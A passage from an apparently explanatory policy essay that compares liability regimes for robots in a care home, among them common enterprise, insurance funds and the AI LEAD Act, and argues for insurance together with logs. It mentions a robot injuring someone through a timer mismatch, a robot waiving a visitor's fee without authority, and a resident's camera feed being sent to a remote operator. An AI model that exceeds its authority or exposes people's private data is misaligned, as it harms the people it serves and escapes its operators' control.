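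| California's notice | Nobody new, but a regulator could restrict the robots | Everything that existing law requires |
| Vladeck's common enterprise | Any company in the enterprise | That the robot caused the fall and the companies form one enterprise |
| Expert group's unit | Any company in the unit | That one of its parts caused the fall in a way that creates liability |
| Beckers and Teubner's regimes | The home, the maker or a fund | A breach of duty, and which regime applies |
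| AI LEAD Act | The maker and the orchestration company | A defect or another product claim, and that it caused the fall |
| Identifiers, signed permissions and logs | Nobody new | Everything that existing law requires, but with better evidence |

Insurance would help her most, because she could be paid without learning how the planner worked. It would not make the next lift safer unless someone also found the mismatch between the timers, and the log is the best way to find it. The two remedies are more useful together than either is alone. A legislature that could adopt only one should choose insurance for robots that can injure people, because even a perfect record does little for someone who cannot pay a lawyer to use it.

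Traceability takes priority in the other events at the care home. An injury insurer would not pay the visitor's $400 fee, but a recording of the conversation at the desk would prove that the robot waived it. The mattress seller could learn from a signed permission that the home was buying for the orchestration company. The resident whose camera feed went to a remote operator has no medical bill to send to anyone, but she needs the log entry that shows who was watching.
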